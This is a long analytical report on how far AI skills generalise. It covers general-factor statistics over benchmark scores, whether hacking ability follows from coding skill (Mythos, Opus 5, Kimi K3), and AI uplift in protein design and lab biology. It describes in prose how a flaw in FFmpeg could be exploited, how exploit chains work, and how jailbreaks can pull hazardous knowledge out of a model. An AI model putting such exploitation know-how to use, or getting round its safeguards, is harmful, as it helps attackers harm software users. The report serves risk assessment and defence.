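| Maths (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

So maths training can make a model better or worse at programming, depending on the method. Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. On a planning test, for example, all three copies rose from 11% to between 65% and 69%, perhaps only because the untrained model didn't answer in the expected form.

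Huan and colleagues also compared the words each trained copy produced with those the original model was most likely to produce. Reinforcement learning mostly changed the use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed the use of many words unrelated to the task. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthened a general habit of reasoning and changed little else in the model.

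Transfer also depends on the subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on one of four domains and calculated how much accuracy it could guarantee on the others. Training on maths raised the guaranteed accuracy in all three other domains, by up to 25.9 points. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the guaranteed accuracy in maths by 4 points. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on open-ended chat requests improved maths and coding almost as much as training on maths did. There was less transfer in the other direction. The model's open-ended writing soon stopped improving when training only checked whether answers were correct.

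### Extracting a general factor

These experiments change one thing and observe the effect, but they use fairly small models. For the leading models, researchers mostly have to work from published scores. They analyze these scores with a method from psychology, where Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe the calculation for AI in *Safetywashing*. They put the scores in a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that hard and easy tests count equally. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, which is called the first principal component. If this component explains most of the differences between models, and every benchmark has a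 positive weight, it is a general capability factor.

Take five invented models and three benchmarks:

| Model | Released | Coding | Maths | Biology | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 30 | 40 | −2.06 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 50 | 30 | −1.20 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 40 | 50 | −0.40 |
| D | 2025 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 1.61 |
| E | 2025 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 2.06 |

Each benchmark has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1. The correlation is 0.9 between coding and maths, 0.8 between coding and biology, and 0.6 between maths and biology. In matrix form:

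R = [1, 0.9, 0.8; 0.9, 1, 0.6; 0.8, 0.6, 1]

The weights *w* of the first component are the solution of R*w* = λ*w* with the largest λ. Here λ is 2.54, and the weights are 0.62 for coding, 0.57 for maths and 0.54 for biology. The three standardised columns have a total variance of 3, and the component explains 2.54 ÷ 3, or 85%, of it. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above average in coding and maths and 1.41 above in biology, so its general score is 0.62 × 0.71 + 0.57 × 0.71 + 0.54 × 1.41, or about 1.61.

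A second component explains another 14%. It has a large positive weight on biology and a large negative one on maths, so models that score high on it are better at biology than expected from their maths.

### What the scores of real models look like

Ren and colleagues applied this method to 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks, and the first component explained 71% of the variance. They then correlated each model's general score with its score on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help somebody build weapons or attack computers. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.81 for chemistry. They published these with a minus sign because they counted hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety. GPQA, an ordinary science test, had a correlation of 0.78 with the general score, so in 2024 hazardous knowledge rose with general ability at least as reliably as harmless knowledge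 did.

Epoch AI measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree on the order in which they rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test. The sample is small, with 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI's page gives both numbers) and as few as five models in common for some pairs.

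Epoch AI also combines about 40 benchmarks into a general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope *s*. In its simplest form, ignoring lucky guesses, the expected score is an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the curves together lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The median correlation between the index and its benchmarks is 0.90, partly because the index is built from those benchmarks. Epoch AI calls the single number over-simplified. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that one model can be better at coding while another is better at understanding images.

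Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for differences between models that a single capability score leaves out. The first component explained only about half of the variance this time, perhaps because the data covered more varied benchmarks. A second, smaller dimension was borderline statistically significant. Models at one end of this dimension were good at long computer tasks and poor at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, which apparently did not also make the models exceptional at maths.

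Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, also found two dimensions in a larger data set. They collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though about three-quarters of the possible scores were missing. When they hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them, using two factors gave the best predictions. All 133 benchmarks have a positive weight on the main factor. From a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

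Their second factor separates coding and long documents from web research and competition maths. CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, falls at the maths end rather than with the coding tests. This pattern supports only tentative conclusions, because the factor may partly separate new tests from old ones. The maths contests at that end date from 2026, and several of the models at the coding end are older versions of Claude.

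The number of dimensions researchers find depends partly on their rules for counting them. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one factor that explained almost 70% of the variance and up to two more that exceeded chance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor, explaining 75% of the variance, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. But *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors. On seven of them, the best models were fairly small (7 to 13 billion parameters) and had training that closely matched the skill. This is hard to reconcile with a single ability that simply grows with size, although the sample contained few very large models.

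### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–60% in human intelligence tests. Krakauer then grouped the models by release date and repeated the calculation with four benchmarks. The share was 92% from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after that, when reasoning models arrived. These models write out long chains of working before they answer, which helps much more with hard maths than with recalling facts.

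The explanation is plausible, but the 64% comes from four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores in each column at random, which removes any real relation between the benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance would produce that figure more often with four models. The scores from the last period therefore can't show whether the general factor was weak, strong or absent.

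The drop from 92% to 80% is at best a hint of specialisation, because it comes from samples of only eight and seven models. When leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, the remaining gaps between them are mostly noise, and noise in one test doesn't correlate with noise in another. The correlations would then fall even if the underlying skills were still rising together. Krakauer's statistical test also did not support a second factor in any of the seven samples large enough to test.

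### Taking out the calendar

Almost all of these analyses have a more serious problem, similar to the common shocks in the patent data. Models released years apart differ in size, data, training methods and budgets, so any two skills that both improved over those years will correlate.

The five invented models show how misleading this can be. Their coding and biology scores have a correlation of 0.8, but of the two models from 2023, B is better at coding and worse at biology than A, and the same is true of E and D in 2025. If we subtract each benchmark's straight-line trend over the years, the correlation falls to −1. The first component then explains 90% of the variance, more than before, but it now represents a trade-off between biology and the other two subjects. A high percentage therefore means little until we check the signs of the weights and the dates of the models.

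Epoch AI gives the example of METR's benchmark of long tasks, which has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Several researchers have tried to remove the trend. Krakauer subtracted a straight line for release date from each benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did much the same with twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, where one model can appear at several effort settings. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size instead, having found that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. (The Kearns figures below are as Zhu reports them.)

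| Data and measure | Before | After removing the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, five benchmarks, share of first component | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, four benchmarks, share of first component | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu, all configurations, share of first factor | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one row per model, share of first factor | 90.2% | 66.1% |
| Kearns, average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |

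(Zhu's shares leave out the variation that is unique to one benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with Krakauer's.)

The general factor shrinks but remains in every row. Unlike in the invented example, all of Krakauer's correlations stayed positive. The size of the correction is very uncertain, though. The 95% interval for Zhu's 14.9-point drop runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

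Removing the trend may also remove too much. If better reasoning improves every skill, and reasoning improves each year, the adjustment subtracts the effect that researchers are looking for. Zhu notes that release date is a proxy for everything that comes with newer models, including genuine progress. The raw correlation therefore probably overstates how closely the skills are related, and the adjusted one may understate it.

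Comparing models of similar age reduces the effect of release date. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024. In both groups, reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. But each group still contained very large and very small models, so differences in size could still explain the result.

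The best way to tell whether skills share a cause or just improve at the same time is to run an experiment. A developer could train two copies of one model that differ only in how much coding practice they get, then test both on biology and hacking. If the extra coding practice raises the other scores, the skills share a cause. If it doesn't, the correlations in published scores must come from something else that developers improved at the same time. Huan and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with maths, and their result favours a common cause, at least for reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether this holds for the leading models, because they are far larger and have already had intensive training in many subjects.

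### Developers train for the tests

Besides release dates, models have in common that their developers prepare them for the benchmarks they know customers and journalists will look at. A company that trains separately for twenty benchmarks will raise all twenty scores, and the first principal component of those scores will look the same as if one ability had improved.

Epoch AI calls these two possibilities "contingent" and "deep". In the contingent case, developers have to pay for every improvement separately. In the deep case, raising one underlying ability improves everything. Epoch AI thinks the second dimension in its data is weak evidence for the contingent view, and that heavy spending on specialised training data would be stronger evidence. But developers might buy such data even if it also helped with other tasks. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than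 a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. Thomson's account is probably closer to how a language model works than either extreme.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't prepared for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Hazardous knowledge is a candidate, since developers have little reason to train for it. The strong correlations that Ren and colleagues found are therefore some evidence for automatic transfer. But much of the material in a weapons test is ordinary virology or chemistry, which models learn from textbooks, and a model that knows the answers may still be unable to do the work.

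Benchmarks also tend to agree more when they share an answer format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did, with a coefficient of 0.28 against 0.14. The main divide was between tests graded by another AI model and tests with a fixed answer key. Correlations among exam-style tests may therefore overstate how well an exam predicts open-ended work, such as planning an attack or an experiment.

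### Why a shared factor does not rule out removing a skill

A general factor describes how existing models differ from each other, not what would happen if a developer deliberately built a model with a gap, for example by leaving a subject out of the training data. Similarly, the strong correlation between engine power and top speed in cars only shows that few manufacturers have limited speed separately. They can do so by fitting a speed limiter, which doesn't make the engine weaker.

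If a developer spent an extra year improving only a model's coding, the effect on its hacking or biology skills would depend on how much coding practice transfers to them. Rankings of finished models don't measure that transfer, so a correlation of 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of a gain in coding would carry over.

Some properties of models already vary independently of general ability. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.43). Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, but that the two kinds of refusal need separate dimensions. Developers can evidently change what a model is willing to do without changing its general ability by the same amount. But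 a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have the knowledge, and a successful jailbreak can extract it.

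## Hacking and software defence: a by-product of coding skill

Developers have far more reason to teach a model to write and repair software than to teach it about weapons. Hacking takes much of the same skill as coding, so it is a good case for testing how far a dangerous ability follows from a useful one.

Most security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes that an attacker can exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a code library that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg splits each frame of a video into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. Blocks that belong to no slice get the number 65,535. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so this does no harm. But if an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is also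 numbered 65,535, because the numbering starts at 0. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice and writes data where it shouldn't. Human reviewers and automated tools had missed the flaw for 16 years.

A programmer repairing this flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to notice that two numbers can collide and then trace what the program does next.

Neither hacking nor software defence needs much besides a computer, so no laboratory work slows them down. A model can read the code, guess where a mistake might be, run the program and see whether it crashes. Standard tools detect memory errors automatically. Carlini and colleagues ran their model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen other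 problems.

### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker who can crash a program still has much to do before breaking into it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof of concept, which only shows that an attacker can reach a flaw, from an exploit, which gives the attacker some useful power. In a browser, an attacker might start with an error that corrupts a little memory, turn it into a way to read and write memory at chosen addresses, and use that to make the browser run the attacker's own code. The attacker also has to get past defences such as the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from everything else. Many flaws never lead to a working exploit. The one in FFmpeg lets an attacker write only a few bytes, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

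Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, improved on earlier models far more at exploiting flaws than at causing crashes. In Anthropic's test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in outside data) in about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached level 1 in 150–175 cases, level 2 in about 100, and level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 1 or 2 in 595 cases, roughly twice as many as either earlier model. It also reached levels 3 and 4 a handful of times and level 5, which neither earlier model reached, ten times.

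The difference was even larger when the models started from known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did it 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the new skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that's right, a developer can create a hacking tool without trying to.

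### How big the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into an index like Epoch's general capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

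Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Serious recorded vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and reported four that weren't real. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this kind of work is more that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

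Government testers also found that AI had become much better at carrying out whole attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, while no model could solve any of them before April 2025. However, the simulated network has no active defenders, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

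In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares this with METR's results for software engineering, which imply a doubling every 4.2 months. At these rates, task length grows roughly sixfold a year in hacking and sevenfold in programming. The similarity suggests that hacking ability may be a by-product of coding skill, but AISI's estimate of the doubling time for security tasks was 8 months as recently as November 2025. Two skills can also improve at the same speed because developers work on both, as the problem of release dates in general benchmarks showed.

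### A model without hacking practice

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, provides the best evidence so far on whether hacking skill follows automatically from coding skill. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training either Opus 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks. If so, Opus 5's improvement in hacking over Opus 4.8 must have come from something else.

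Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both with Mythos 5, the company's strongest hacking model at the time. The last column below gives the share of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 covered:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Open-source software, complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
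| Chrome's V8 engine, full exploits (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| Multi-stage attacks completed (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 almost caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and closed between a third and three-quarters of the gap on most of the rest. This is strong evidence that much of the skill is a by-product of better coding. But Opus 5 is still worse at building exploits, even though it is about as good as Mythos 5 or better on many general tests, which suggests that hacking doesn't depend only on general ability. Mythos 5 may have had more practice at building exploits, or it may differ in some other way, such as size.

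AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on "The Last Ones", and it took over the network in 8 of 10 attempts. So about three and a half months after Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, a model without hacking practice was about as good as Mythos Preview at attacking a small, weakly defended network. But "no cybersecurity tasks" is Anthropic's own description of its training, and training in ordinary programming presumably includes a lot of debugging, which is close to looking for security flaws.

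Later models are stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports that the model matches or beats Mythos 5 across the company's security tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen material in training about the software flaws in that test, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. It did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

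*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how Irregular, an outside security firm, tested the model on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. It improved on the older model at nearly everything except evading detection, where its success rate was 52%, compared with 51%. The evasion suite had only 22 tasks, so this result may not mean much, but it suggests that hacking skills don't all improve at the same rate.

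### The case for special training

Beren Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that most of Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability came from practice at hacking. Hacking suits reinforcement learning almost perfectly because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than inventing one. Developers also have an enormous amount of free software to practise on, and Anthropic already had the isolated test environments it used for training in coding. Mythos Preview improved hugely at hacking, substantially at coding and less at most other things. Millidge thinks a spike like that normally means the developer trained for the skill directly.

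Coding skill still matters in this account. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A model that codes well will sometimes stumble on a working attack, and training can build on that. But the developer has to choose to do that training, so it could leave hacking undeveloped, at least in part, without giving up coding.

Millidge calls the argument highly speculative and had no inside information. Anthropic's statement contradicts the main claim, and Anthropic knows how it trained its model, though it also has an interest in how people see it. The Opus 5 results count against the stronger version of the argument. Opus 4.8 built almost no full exploits for V8 and Opus 5 built 99, and Anthropic says it kept security tasks out of the training of both. Sudden gains can also come from modest improvements at each step of an exploit,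 because every step has to work. If an attack takes ten steps, raising the success rate of each from 70% to 95% raises the chance of completing it from 3% to 60%.

Still, given the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, special training could matter, and Millidge may well be right that it would help.

### Why Kimi K3 fell short

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, seems to show that a model can be good at coding without being equally good at hacking. It did nearly as well as the leading models on general benchmarks, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it far behind at hacking. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it failed to run its own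 code in any of the 41 cases, while the best US models succeeded in 20 on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals don't explain the gap. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain it. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable, a version of the Mythos model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would contain plenty of coding but few exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the test results fit this account.

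They do, but a lack of hacking examples can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 5 apparently had no hacking practice either and did far better. The training method might matter more. Huan and colleagues found that imitation improved a model's maths but not its programming. A model built largely by imitation could likewise match its teacher on familiar tests without gaining the skills behind them. However, the accusation against Moonshot is unproven.

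A simpler possibility is that Kimi K3 was just a few months behind closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two earlier open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Kimi K3's 17 steps are close to the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. By that standard, its hacking was normal for an open-weight model and its general scores were unusually high, possibly because developers prepare for well-known benchmarks.

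AISI also points out that a model that gets stuck in a simulated network may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at long plans. Kimi K3 also did poorly on ExploitBench, where the target is a single program, but building an exploit takes many steps too. The joint evaluation was preliminary and used few tests, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The most likely explanation seems to be that Kimi K3 lags in long, difficult coding work, perhaps made worse by distillation. In that case, coding and hacking skill would still be linked, but general benchmarks would be a poor measure of the coding skill that hacking needs.

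### What the same skill does for defence

AI's defensive skills were briefly ahead of its offensive ones. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it announced Mythos Preview, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that the same improvements had made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. There are few measurements of patching ability, and only one benchmark in Epoch AI's security index is explicitly about defence.

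The companies that used Mythos Preview were mostly impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models of this kind did a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks.

Finding flaws faster doesn't fix them, though. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. People had to confirm the serious ones before Anthropic reported them, and then the maintainers had to write and release repairs. Some of this checking may become unnecessary, because experts who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. But users still have to install the update, and better AI does little to speed that up.

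Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. ExploitBench gives the model an unpatched program and the patch for it, which is what an attacker has in the days or weeks before users update. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution for 21 of the 41 flaws. So AI makes it more dangerous to update slowly, even if it also helped write the patch.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did with fuzzers, tools that feed programs random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of software security. However, a fuzzer only finds crashes and leaves the hard work of building an exploit to a person, while Mythos Preview can do both, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected partners so that they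 could start repairs before similar models became widely available.

The balance between attackers and defenders may also depend on money. AISI found that models get further the more computing power they use. Willison (2026) reports Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers spend on using them. A small company would struggle to do that. But the curl result suggests that searching a well-checked program eventually finds few new flaws, and the maintainers of a shared library can protect all its users with one search. Old devices and abandoned programs are worse off, because an attacker can use AI to find their flaws and nobody is left to fix them.

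## Biology: design moves with AI, laboratory work moves less

Better AI can speed up every step of a hacking project, because all of it can be done on a computer, but in biology someone eventually has to put cells in a dish and wait. To develop a new drug, a team has to learn what other biologists already know, design a molecule on a computer, make it, test it, and produce it in quantity. Better AI clearly speeds up the first two steps. It has had less effect on the others so far, and people disagree about how long that will last.

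### Knowledge

By early 2025, language models were beating specialists on biology exams. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, beat every earlier model on three of the four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

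Those scores are for the model alone. Uplift is how much better people perform with AI than with other resources such as the internet, so measuring it requires human participants. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight sets. (An LLM is a large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Participants could use several leading models from mid-2025 in the AI condition and only the internet in the other.

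With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so it slightly overstates the gain in accuracy. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, who had much more time than the 15 to 30 minutes per question that the experts had. The written and multiple-choice results also come from only ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it. Still, the effect is large, and it could have been larger, because the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with AI help.

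AI made no clear difference on one long virology task. The people without AI scored 58.2% on it and the people with AI scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key research paper for that task, and they think this turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information. (A missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result harder to interpret.)

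### Protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can attach to. Many medicines work by attaching to a target in the body. To design a small protein that does this, called a binder, researchers pick a shape that fits the target, look for an amino acid sequence that should fold into it, and use a structure predictor to discard candidates that probably won't work.

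Specialised AI models have done each of these jobs. RFdiffusion generates shapes, ProteinMPNN proposes sequences, and AlphaFold or ESMFold predicts how a sequence will fold. In 2025, OpenAI trained a separate protein model, GPT-4b micro, on proteins together with information about their evolution and function (*Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*).

By November 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose models could do part of this work themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that they can design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and screened the candidates. The protein company Onava tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed binding, with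 at least one success for every target. But oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The two figures come from separate experiments, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. Specialised models also did part of the work for GPT-6.2, so its 35 successes don't show that it could have designed a binder alone.

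The second experiment left more of the work to the general models, but the task was easier because they started from antibodies that already bound their targets. The models rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. In a similar test on pieces of five antibody drugs, 179 of 272 new versions (66%) still bound their targets.

In computer tests, OpenAI's models beat specialised tools at some tasks but not others. Its best internal model successfully designed a protein around a fixed fragment 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and DiffDock-L 50%. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised some of the test material during training. The models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from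 its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

### Whether general models replace the specialised ones

In August 2026, Anthropic got a higher success rate with a different approach, in which its models installed and ran existing specialised tools. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound (27%), and that at least one worked for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins.

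It is debatable how much credit the general models deserve for this. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, notes that Anthropic gave them about 30,000 tokens of instructions (a token is a word or part of one) on which tools to use and how to filter designs. The project used 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes most of the success to ESMFold2, a new specialised model that Claude was instructed to use for scoring. On this account, the general model made the tools much easier to use but didn't improve them.

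Specialised tools are also still improving. In one common test, a model ranks variants of a protein by how well they work. In September 2026, *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) raised the record correlation between such rankings and laboratory measurements from 0.518 to 0.556. General models trail the best specialised tools on this kind of task. In a comparison cited in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), the best of thirteen general models beat most tools that use only the protein's sequence, but not the leading specialised tool.

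General ability may not automatically bring knowledge of proteins. The same paper cites tests in which two recent Claude models predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein models did. Earlier Claude models did worse, and the models tested from other companies showed little or no such skill. If general ability were enough, the other companies' models should presumably have done better. Differences in training data seem a likelier explanation, though this is only a guess.

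The pass-through from AI to protein design depends on whether general models outperform the specialised tools. If they only match them, delaying general models would have little effect on what an expert laboratory can design, because the specialised tools already exist and anyone can download many of them. The delay would mostly affect people who can't run those tools. But if general models move well ahead, as OpenAI's internal model may have done on some tasks, the best design tool will arrive with each new general model, and pass-through for the design step will be close to 1.

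Protein design would also become harder to slow separately. A funder can decline to pay for a specialised protein model without affecting chatbots or coding tools, but that option disappears once the skill is part of a general model.

### At the bench

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by the research nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without instructions, and had to figure out which materials and methods to use. All had internet access, and half also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and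 Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Three of them formed the core workflow: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site published the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
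|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result, in the last row, amounts to five people in one group and four in the other, a difference that easily arises by chance (P = 0.759).

Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

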